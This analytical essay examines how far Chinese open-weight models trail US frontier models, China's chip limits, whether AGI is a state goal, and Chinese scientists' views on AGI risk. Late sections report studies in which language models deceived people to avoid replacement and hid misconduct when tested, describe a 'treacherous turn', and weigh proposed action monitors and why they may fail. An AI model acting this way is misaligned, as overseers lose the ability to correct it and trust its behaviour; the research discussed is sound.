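*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, was at 368.

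A lag measured like this grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date, Moonshot was 52 days behind. In June, somebody asked online how long Chinese models would need to reach the level of Claude Fable, then the newest American model. Elon Musk guessed the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long. On the same index, Tang was right, although it was a competitor's model that passed Claude Fable 5.

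The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and Jaeho Lee for the research group Epoch AI, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the estimate to 16 October 2026.

Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), have also estimated the gap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives AISI's estimate. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported the result and noted that Mozilla campaigns for open models.

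| Source | Date in 2026 | Models | What the tests cover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Best open models | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
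| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

Raschka's figure and Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure differ partly because they describe different models. Epoch AI published its estimate a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared. The gap also depends on which ability is measured. Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro's predecessor, was 95 days behind in Raschka's general comparison when its weights were released. But in July, after British and American government testers examined the model, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that it was far behind at exploiting security flaws.

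The Decoder suggested that the shortfall might be due to distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A plausible explanation is that American companies restrict help with hacking, which leaves Chinese developers fewer good answers to copy in that field than in one like ordinary programming.

The choice of tests also affects the general figures, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public benchmarks but not to tests they have never seen. *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that V4 Pro was close to the American models of the day by DeepSeek's account, but nearer to GPT-5, a model eight months older, on CAISI's partly private tests. The article adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda and that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI found a widening one. But a forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*,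 found the same pattern, with a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed that the gap was six months. Three months is therefore probably near the low end of the true range for general ability.

All these figures compare released models. Laboratories finish models before they publish them and keep some back, so American companies may have reached a given score earlier in private, as Raschka points out. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, so a comparison of generally available models would leave it out. Chinese companies may also have stronger models in reserve, though outsiders can't tell how strong. In July, Reuters reported that Beijing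 was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. Such limits could widen the gap measured from open-weight models without changing the gap between the best models each country has.

### Too few chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Liang said in his 2024 interview that the chip embargo was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. At the January 2026 summit Lin estimated that American computing power was 10 to 100 times China's. He added that Chinese companies used most of their computing power to serve existing customers, while their American rivals could put large amounts into research on the next generation. Yao saw electricity supply as a Chinese strength,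 and named lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips) and the software around the chips as the main bottlenecks.

Chinese chips relieve part of the shortage. Running a finished model on them is easier than training a new one, because training requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks without failing. According to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips after pressure from the authorities, but ran into unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's software. By April 2026 there were reports that DeepSeek had relied on chips from Huawei and Cambricon for its V4 model.

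Zhipu's September work shows progress on the easier task, running models for customers, which the company does on more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators. Tang still complained of tight memory, slow connections, missing software and documentation so thin that his engineers had to guess. They had to trade one scarce resource for another, for example by repeating calculations instead of storing the results.

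Companies also economise on the models themselves. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, which usually costs much less than building a new base model. Moonshot also stores K3's parameters in a four-bit format, which needs about a quarter of the memory of the common sixteen-bit format. Even so, K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of at least 64 accelerators for running it, so most people who download the model cannot run it on their own machines.

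Distillation is another way to save resources, and the most disputed. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of using fake accounts to collect answers from American models on a large scale. The USCC bulletin treats this as a way around the export controls, since the developer gets some of the benefit of American computing power without buying the chips. Thezvi thought distillation was clearly part of the explanation for K3, but nowhere near all of it.

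These methods help a company follow more than lead. Yao said that once someone has shown that an approach works, Chinese teams can reproduce it within months, often with very few chips, but that too few people will bet on something unproven. Self-improvement may be harder for a company short of chips. Tang's letter describes it as using computing power to save engineers' time, and suggests that American companies want clusters of one or two million chips so that their models can train themselves.

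### "First we have to catch up"

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories regard catastrophe as a problem for whoever is ahead, the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 in an article carried by Mint (2026). They said that they still trailed American laboratories by months or more and that the technology was too immature for an existential threat to be close. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said, as a partial explanation, that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced, and that Chinese researchers do not have the same habit of assessing effects on society. The article gives no number for the engineers who held this view.

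The position makes some sense, because if greater capability brings a new kind of danger, the leading laboratory should encounter it first, and a follower can learn from what happens there. But the follower has only as much time as the gap between them, and every estimate of that gap in the table is under nine months.

Cyberattack is the best test so far of how far Chinese companies are behind the frontier, because a dangerous ability has already spread from a frontier model to a Chinese one. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, but Epoch AI's researchers reached a similar conclusion about the model's abilities. In October, the Epoch AI researchers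 reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

Zhipu was cautious at first. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that only selected security partners could use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments. By late September, Fasano and colleagues described a released model whose safeguards attackers could easily get around. The danger was real even though Zhipu came second, and it may have been harder to contain than with Mythos, because Anthropic could still withdraw access to Mythos, whereas nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

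Loss of control has no comparable precedent. A lag of a few months means that a Chinese self-improving system would probably come later, but it has no bearing on whether that system would escape oversight. Even the delay might disappear if Zhipu's loop starts to produce better models, since the company would then depend less on following others. Tang is less calm about the risk than the engineers. He wrote in his July letter that the urgency about safety is not groundless and that work on superintelligence and on its alignment must advance together. He ended the letter by telling staff that anything short of the summit is failure.

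## Is AGI a goal of the Chinese state?

Writers on this question often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the Chinese state funds AGI research, that it has made AGI a goal, and that it is racing to build AGI first. A grant to a laboratory is enough to show funding. A national goal should appear in a national plan, preferably with a date or a measure of success. A race also implies urgency, which would show up as deadlines, exceptional spending or a willingness to sacrifice other aims.

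There is strong evidence that the Chinese state funds AGI research, since state money supports BIGAI, CASIA and BAAI. The dispute is over whether AGI is a goal of the state and whether China is racing to build it, and much of this depends on how to interpret a few phrases that officials wrote between 2017 and 2026.

### The disputed phrase of 2017

The State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The characters 通用人工智能 occur only once in the plan's Chinese text, in the first of eight entries in a box of basic research topics. That entry, on "big data intelligence theory", ends with 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which could mean "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general artificial intelligence".

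The grammar also allows a weaker reading. Tongyong ("general") may modify "artificial intelligence", which gives mathematical models of AGI, or "mathematical models", which gives general-purpose models for use in AI. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), produced by China specialists, has "data-driven common AI data models and theories", which does not suggest AGI, though it mistranslates "mathematical" as "data".

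Usage in the rest of the plan favours the weaker reading. The plan also applies tongyong to computer chips, software, technical standards and computing architectures, and each time it means "general-purpose" or "common". Elsewhere, the plan calls for hybrid systems that combine people and machines, with learning and thinking that approach or exceed human intelligence (接近或超过人类智能水平). Such systems are not AGI in the usual sense.

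The Jamestown Foundation, which traces China's pursuit of AGI back to this plan, also relies on the phrase 强泛化能力 ("strong generalization capabilities"). In machine learning, a system generalises if it performs well on examples that were not in its training data. Narrow AI can do this too. For example, a program that only reads X-rays generalises well if it reads them correctly at a hospital that was not covered by its training data. The Jamestown article is also inconsistent, because it quotes the characters for general AI from the 2017 box, then states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term.

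The 2017 plan lists general AI among dozens of research topics but not among its targets, where a national goal would naturally appear. By 2030, China was to lead the world in AI and have a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The drafters also hoped for major breakthroughs by then in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. At most, the plan shows that somebody thought general AI was worth including as a research topic.

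### The Politburo and the Beijing city government in 2023

The Party's top leadership took up the term in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The official summary of a Politburo meeting on the economy included the instruction 要重视通用人工智能发展, "attach importance to the development of general artificial intelligence". It also called for a good environment for innovation and for attention to risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* calls the mention brief and finds no other use of the term in a major national policy document until 2026.

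An instruction from the Politburo has far more authority than an entry in a list of research topics, but this one is weak as a goal. The Politburo told officials to take general AI seriously but gave them no result to achieve and no deadline. ChatGPT had also just shown how versatile a single system could be, so it is hard to know whether the Politburo meant machines with human abilities or models like ChatGPT.

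Less than a month later, the Beijing city government published "Several Measures for Promoting the Innovation and Development of General Artificial Intelligence" (北京市促进通用人工智能创新发展的若干措施). According to the Jamestown Foundation, the city planned to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training data, pay for research on large models and build platforms for evaluating general AI. It also promised to explore "new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems.

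Beijing's officials seem to have used "general AI" to mean both AGI and large language models. The city was looking for a new path to general AI, which implies that nobody had reached it yet. But it also wanted to apply general AI to government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars, which makes sense only if some form of it already existed, and in 2023 that was true of large language models but not of AGI.

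### From AI Plus to the 15th Five-Year Plan

The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025 never use the term "artificial general intelligence". The closest phrase is 支持多路径技术探索 ("support technical exploration along multiple paths"), in a passage on basic theory and model design. The numerical targets are for the adoption rate of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications, which is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In principle, China could meet both targets with existing models. By 2035, China is to have entered a new stage of the "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society".

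AI Plus includes some support for frontier research. The State Council wants faster progress on very large computing clusters and major scientific discoveries, and it encourages talented researchers to explore AI's "no man's land" (无人区). These measures would help a country trying to build AGI, but they would also serve other goals, such as better medicines and cheaper computing.

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 finally gave the term "general AI" a prominent place in a national plan. In the final Chinese text, the clause on exploring paths to general AI (探索通用人工智能发展路径) appears in a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. It ends a sentence that encourages work on multimodal models, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence.

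A comparison with the earlier AI Plus document suggests that the drafters of the five-year plan added the clause deliberately. They reused AI Plus wording in the same passage, including identical phrases about more efficient training methods and a system for evaluating models. Between those two phrases, they inserted the reference to general AI, which AI Plus lacked.

The plan's wording is cautious, since exploring paths to AGI does not commit the state to achieving it. Concordia AI, in its newsletter, interprets the clause as implying neither a near-term timeline nor confidence in any one approach. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators concerns AGI. The closest is the share of GDP that comes from the core industries of the digital economy, with a target of raising it from 10.5% to 12.5%. AGI is also missing from the named industries of the future, which include quantum technology, nuclear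 fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI.

DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) collects expert comments on the plan. In it, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, pointed out that the government's work report for 2026 did not mention AGI. She concluded that officials see AGI as a longer-term aim, worth including in a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan. Her inference is reasonable because the two documents came out at the same meetings and the work report sets the priorities for the coming year.

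The plan's box on frontier science has a passage that comes at least as close to mentioning AGI as the clause about paths, which Costigan thought was the closest the plan came. The entry on brain research ends with 构建类脑通用智能系统, "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems". Like the 2017 phrase, this is ambiguous, and could also mean "general-purpose intelligent systems". But a system modelled on the brain is less likely to mean an ordinary chatbot, and "build" is firmer than "explore". The entry favours the route that CASIA has taken. The box's separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model design, algorithms, data and safety, but does not mention general intelligence.

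### The argument that AGI is central

In October 2025, five months before the legislature adopted the five-year plan, the Jamestown Foundation argued that the central government set general intelligence as a research aim in 2017, that local governments turned this aim into programmes, and that AI Plus then tied it to national targets. It added that frontier research and applications support each other, so a government that promotes applications may still be serious about AGI. The 2017 wording is too weak to support the first claim, but the rest of the argument does not depend on that claim.

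In Kuo's interview *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, CSET analysts Hannas and Chang recall that the computer scientist Pei Wang proposed the term 通用人工智能 for the concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Having studied thousands of Chinese documents, they say that writers use the two terms interchangeably and that both countries have the "same endgame" in mind.

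This is hard to reconcile with the view of Hannas and colleagues in 2022 that the Chinese term could describe AI that fell short of human intelligence. Researchers may have coined the term for AGI, but that does not determine what a provincial official meant by it in 2023.

Local programmes show how loosely officials used the term "general AI". In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a "General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Application Competition" with more than 120 companies. Days later, Anhui province co-hosted a national contest of almost the same name with more than 300 teams, and some winners could receive provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up locally. In these titles, "general AI" almost certainly meant large models and the products that companies were building with them, because AGI does not exist and so has no applications to enter in a competition. The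 Jamestown Foundation nevertheless presents both contests as part of the move towards AGI.

Shanghai's programme is better evidence because it looks more like a research agenda. In April 2025 the city invited work on embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general AI. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences also set up a centre for AGI software to study how large models work and develop new kinds of parallel software.

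It is less clear that such programmes reveal the central government's intentions. The timing of Beijing's measures suggests that the city was responding to the Politburo. Local governments also have their own reasons to adopt a fashionable label, since they compete for companies and investment. When they follow national AI policy closely, they may be following its targets for adoption. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), the city's AI plan for 2026–2030, repeats the AI Plus target of more than 90% adoption by 2030 and adds a target of a core AI industry worth over 250 billion yuan.

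There is one sign that local policy also influenced national policy. In 2023 the city of Beijing promised to explore "new paths" to general AI, and national planners adopted a very similar clause in 2026. The resemblance may be accidental, because "exploring paths" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy, but it fits the Jamestown Foundation's view that local experiments prepared the way for national policy.

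The argument is weakest on AI Plus. Jamestown Foundation calls the programme's targets "AGI-linked" and says the new "AI-native" companies have operating logics "rooted in general intelligence". The State Council's phrase for these companies is 基于人工智能, which means "based on artificial intelligence". The article makes a similar leap when it concludes from a June 2025 meeting at MIIT that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. Officials at that meeting discussed plans for 通用大模型, or general-purpose large models, which Chinese companies already sell.

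The claim that applications and AGI research support each other is more convincing. Applications bring in revenue and data that can be used for frontier research, and their economic results make the expense easier to justify. A government that wanted AGI could therefore sensibly begin by spreading the AI it already had. China's frequent talk about factories and hospitals does not show whether it wants AGI, because a government that cared only about economic growth would promote the same applications.

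The Jamestown Foundation argued that AGI was becoming an explicit aim of policy at a time when the most recent national AI programme did not mention it. The five-year plan then did, so the foundation deserves some credit for the prediction. But the plan mentions AGI only in one clause and one entry in a box, which is too little to call the goal "central".

### The argument that applications come first

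Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue the opposing view in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers regard current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. In their account, China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. The leaders hoped AI would raise productivity and let China move away from growth based on cheap exports.

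The article appeared in September 2025, and the five-year plan has since weakened one part of it, because the state has now instructed people at least to explore AGI. The article's account of advisers' views is plausible and fits the doubts that many Chinese scientists have expressed about language models, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do not name the advisers or say how many they mean.

In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier. Rinehart relied mainly on the April 2025 Politburo study session, where the official message was to keep AI "application-oriented". The Jamestown Foundation used the same session to argue the reverse, because Xi also spoke of seizing the initiative. Neither quotes Xi as naming AGI, so the session is poor evidence for either side.

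Rinehart also cites a ChinaTalk report on the annual political meetings. In 2023 some delegates called for an AGI "moonshot", but by 2024 most considered AGI a distant goal with little connection to China's economic situation. Delegates do not make policy, but the change suggests that the excitement after ChatGPT did not lead directly to a national programme.

The best evidence for this side is the change between the last two five-year plans. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, the 14th plan, for 2021 to 2025, treated AI mainly as a field of frontier science, whereas the 15th concentrates on using it productively. Chinese planners thus turned towards applications in the same years that American companies became preoccupied with AGI. Concordia AI notes the new clause on AGI but judges that Beijing is still focused on nearer-term uses.

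These arguments are convincing that the Chinese state ranks other goals above AGI, but less convincing that AGI is not a goal at all, because a large state can pursue a secondary goal for many years at modest cost. China's interest in brain-inspired AI has followed roughly this pattern since the 2000s.

### What the money shows

A state determined to build AGI would have to pay for it, so China's spending could in principle show whether AGI is a state goal. In November 2024 the USCC recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of anything like it in China.

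The recommendation appears in the translator's introduction to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), an article from the Chinese army's newspaper. The original title uses the English letters "AGI", which shows that military writers in China are interested in the concept. The article is an opinion piece and is not evidence of a weapons programme or a budget.

Neither AI Plus nor the AI chapters of the five-year plan allocate a sum to AGI. Contributors to DigiChina's forum identified much broader support. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, reported that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by about 30%. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, pointed to a finance ministry proposal to give domestic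 products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing. He also mentioned energy subsidies that had reportedly halved power costs for some data centres with Chinese AI chips.

Any of this could help a company that sells accounting software as much as one trying to build AGI. Sun thought the incentives worked by making it profitable for companies to do what the state wanted, without instructions to build a particular model. If that is right, even the officials who approve the money would find it difficult to separate funding for AGI from funding for AI in general.

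The plans for computing power are more revealing. Training a frontier model takes enormous clusters of chips, which China lacks. The five-year plan promises to examine whether building very large AI clusters is justified (论证建设超大规模智算集群, where 论证 is the verb for examining the case for a project). The same chapter also calls for cheaper computing for small and medium-sized businesses. A government racing towards AGI would probably have already decided to build the large clusters.

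A secret programme would not appear in these documents. They also do not include all the money spent on AGI, because it comes from ministries, cities and research funds with separate budgets. The public record is therefore good evidence that the state supports several institutes, but weak evidence of how much it spends on AGI in total. It contains no project comparable in scale to the one the USCC proposed.

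### Competition in AI and a race to AGI

Many people who believe that China is racing to build AGI rely on evidence that it is competing in AI generally. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* is a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, who disagree about whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether the leading laboratories expect it soon, whether investors are funding it, and whether DeepSeek's success changed anything. The believer begins with China's semiconductor funds of 2014, the 2017 target of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Xi's statements about AI's importance. These show ambition, but none is specifically about AGI.

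In its 2017 plan, the State Council wrote of building a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势) in AI. It used the phrase in the opening paragraph, about AI development as a whole, and did not connect it with self-improving machines. Hannas and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion. They took the phrase to imply a lead that would keep growing, because AI might produce better versions of itself. That is a coherent reason to race, since a small head start could become permanent.

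The new five-year plan's language can mislead in the same way. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who also contributed to DigiChina's forum, counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan. Concordia AI counted 30. Chorzempa compared the plan's military metaphors and its talk of winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition to the Trump administration's demand for technological dominance. He was right that both governments treat AI as a strategic technology.

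In the Chinese text, however, the sentence about the strategic initiative refers to China's development in general. The section that likens research to an assault on a fortified position covers chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, materials and biological manufacturing. When the drafters apply such language directly to AI, the goal they name is a strong position in industry, 抢占人工智能产业应用制高点 ("seize the commanding heights of industrial applications of AI").

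Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is between American companies. They argue that these companies use the prospect of a Chinese AGI to ask for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and less regulation. This explains why the claim that China is in the race is popular in the United States, though it doesn't make the claim false. The Chinese state lets companies pursue AGI and has subsidised parts of the industry, but a letter from Zhipu's founder to his staff is not a government commitment.

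### What the answer means for rivalry with the United States

*Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, takes a position between the two sides. It examines four interpretations of China and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. According to the report, AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and perhaps never will. This assessment takes better account of the recent change than the articles from 2025, and it fits the wording of the five-year plan.

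CNAS then considers how AGI might alter the balance of power if it were imminent or already existed. AGI could speed up economic growth, give one country more influence over the world's information, or create new military capabilities. It might also escape control on a large scale, or cause political upheaval. CNAS does not think that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the other. That country would still have to use the system for valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives.

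If CNAS is right, a policy of spreading AI applications is a way to compete. A country whose factories, hospitals and offices already depend on AI might benefit more quickly from a much more capable system, even if it built or obtained that system second. The argument fails if AGI can rapidly improve itself, because the leader might then get so far ahead that experience with older systems would be of little use. CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, and there is no precedent for deciding between these possibilities.

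A mistake about China's intentions would be harmful in either direction. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to build AGI, they may resist safety rules for fear of losing time, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke warn that this belief also damages the prospects for cooperation. If officials wrongly believe that China is indifferent, they could be unprepared for a Chinese breakthrough. CNAS tries to guard against both errors. It recommends diplomatic channels for the two governments to discuss AGI, an exercise to test how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it, and preparations to steal the technology if China develops it first. Chinese planners who read the last two proposals would have a new reason to treat AGI as a matter of national security, whatever they had intended before.

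The documents so far are strong evidence that the state funds AGI research. Since March 2026 they have also supported the claim that AGI is a state goal, though only in a modest sense. National planners want researchers to look for a path to it, but have set no deadline, measure of success or separate budget. The documents do not support the claim that China is racing to reach AGI first. A dated target, a dedicated national fund or a firm decision to build very large computing clusters for AGI would be good reasons to revise that judgement.

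## What Chinese researchers say about the risks of AGI

Several of the Chinese scientists who warn most openly about AGI are also trying to build it. Huang Tiejun chairs BAAI, Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zeng Yi has worked for years on brain-inspired AI. They disagree about what could go wrong, how soon, and whether AGI development should slow down to prevent it.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, dates Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"; Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) summarises an early dispute over whether to attempt strong AI at all. In 2018 Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, wrote in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that mainstream researchers were not aiming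 at strong AI, and advised against actively working on it because of the danger. Huang replied in the next issue that people could not stay content with narrow AI, since nothing could stop the evolution of intelligence.

### Machines that outrun people

Huang had made the case for such machines in a 2015 article, which Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes. He saw no fundamental obstacle to a "superbrain" that copied the human brain, either physically or in software. Machine components can be faster than neurons, and sensors can be more precise than eyes and ears. A machine can also work without rest, cooperate with any number of others and improve its own design. Huang hoped the result would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted it might turn out to be a devil.

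Most of this argument supports the claim that such a machine is possible, and it gives much less support to a date. Huang's forecasts have stayed close to 2045 since 2015, when he expected AGI to come from analogue hardware. In 2024, after language models had become the leading approach, he said that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and far faster. Because his forecast stayed about the same when the expected route changed, it looks more like a general impression than a calculation.

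In March 2023 Huang signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By mid-2025 he was arguing for faster work on defences instead, saying that the answer to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield, not to blunt the spear. He has also called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. Logogram points out that BAAI itself produces little safety research.

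Defences would work better against misuse than against loss of control. Defenders can use the same AI as hackers, although they may still be too slow, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. Huang expects a system that thinks thousands of times faster than its overseers, and people would need a defence that worked before they had encountered such a system.

### The 2021 paper on countermeasures

Huang treated the danger more systematically in the paper he wrote with Liu and five others, including Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a large AI research institute. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) counts the paper among the first signs of concern within China's scientific elite. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a consulting project on AI safety and self-reliance. Liu and colleagues thought that Chinese universities and companies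 were concentrating on developing AI and paying little attention to making AGI safe.

Some Chinese researchers name three sources of risk. One is that people cannot see how a model reaches its conclusions. If a brain-like computer diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate from statistics how often it is right, but they cannot tell which facts about the patient it relied on.

Unreliable software and hardware are another source of risk. Liu and colleagues cite a European rocket that failed because a number was too large for the hardware to hold, and the "flash crash" on Wall Street, which they attribute to a false assumption in an automated system. Both were ordinary engineering failures that did not involve AGI, but a more capable system could do more damage when it failed.

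The remaining source, which they call the uncontrollability of "autonomous consciousness", is the one specific to AGI. People can control the first version of a system that develops itself, but the system may then design the rules of its own further evolution more efficiently than people could. Each improvement makes the next one faster, until people can no longer understand the system.

The best part of the paper explains why such a system would be hard to test. Liu and colleagues compare people and AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an owner who relies on a manager. An AGI could adapt its behaviour to what it knows, so good behaviour in early tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave later. They borrow the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "treacherous turn" for the moment when a machine that obeyed while it was weak stops obeying. This was speculation in 2021. By early 2026,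 Zeng had told the People's Daily about studies in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid misconduct when they recognised that they were being tested.

The proposed remedies include research into how models work, common technical standards, international cooperation and the training of more specialists. The most concrete proposal, by Liu and colleagues, separates a "value network", which guides the system's reasoning, from an "action network", which carries out its decisions. They doubted that developers could directly restrict something as complex as the value network, so they proposed explicit rules for the action network that would block wrong actions one at a time. A separate monitor would follow the sequence of actions and interrupt the system if it departed from the intended values.

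They also wanted developers to choose an AGI's motives before it became too powerful, and took four methods from Bostrom. Developers could:

- write the rules or goals themselves
- train the system to limit its own ambitions
- start with a well-meaning agent and make it more intelligent
- give the system a procedure for working out its own standards

Liu and colleagues saw that each was difficult. For example, a machine told to keep people smiling might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

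Many of the details are unclear. In the section on risks, autonomous consciousness (自主意识) is what makes AGI hard to control, but in the section on remedies, the same Chinese term refers to something researchers should try to produce by teaching AGI to learn how to learn. The published English version uses "consciousness" in both places. Logogram suggests that the term means something like scheming in the section on risks and something like the structure of human learning in the section on remedies. It also doubts that a general learning mechanism would be easier to interpret, since the mechanism might be more abstract than the separate skills it replaced.

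Liu and colleagues' discussion of values has a similar gap. They call evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep those that score well, a feasible way to give a machine human values. But in the next paragraph they write that only a simulation of a whole brain could reproduce human values, because those values took so long to evolve and depend so much on the human brain. They do not explain what would be left for the evolutionary algorithm to do, or who would decide the scores.

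Their safeguards also fit poorly with the danger they describe. Rules that check one action at a time can miss a harmful plan made up of harmless steps. The monitor can cover whole sequences of actions, but it still relies on behaviour, which they had argued might be misleading. They conclude by recommending that AGI serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, although they had described it as a system that develops itself.

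Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote the most alarming claim in the paper by Liu and colleagues, that an intelligence explosion would inevitably lead to catastrophe by default. Liu and colleagues do not separately argue that catastrophe is inevitable. They then recommend a controlled intelligence explosion, so the passage is not a call to stop development.

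Gao has since emphasized development. He told a forum in Hong Kong that fears did not justify limits that held AI back, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by the Russian news site SIA. He made an exception for systems that could go beyond the limits of their design or change their own goals. That exception could be very wide, since it would probably cover a system that rewrites the rules of its own evolution, as AGI does in the 2021 paper.

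### Obedience and the pace of safety work

Zhang Bo, who helped start AI research at Tsinghua University in 1978, thinks people have already lost control of AI. In a 2022 speech, he said researchers had expected this to happen only when machines came close to human intelligence, but it had happened while machines were still crude. He was talking about neural networks, which their developers cannot fully explain or reliably control.

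How alarming this is depends on what "loss of control" means. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026), from Tsinghua's security studies centre, CISS, finds no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, where authors usually treat the term as the opposite of control. Zhang is right in that loose sense, because nobody can guarantee what a neural network will do with an unfamiliar input, but its operators can still switch it off. Huang and Zeng fear systems that would be dangerous because people might no longer be able to switch them off.

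Zhang also argues that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, so people cannot have both full intelligence and full control. This is partly right, since a program that only followed steps its makers had worked out could not solve a problem that was new to them. But the argument does not distinguish freedom to choose methods from freedom to choose goals. A chess program finds moves its programmers never foresaw, but its only goal is still to win at chess. It remains unclear whether developers can give a far more capable system the first freedom without the second, because such a system might adopt new goals, such as gaining resources, as a way of reaching the ones they gave it.

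Zhou Bowen argues that AI safety should advance as fast as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would then show a line at 45 degrees. He thinks safety has fallen behind. His laboratory has one of the largest groups in China working on AI safety.

The law is clear as a slogan but not as a measurement, because safety and capability have no common unit and rescaling either axis changes the angle. Even with agreed units, equal progress from now on would preserve any existing gap, so safety would have to advance faster than capability for some time to catch up. A system twice as capable might also need more than twice as much safety.

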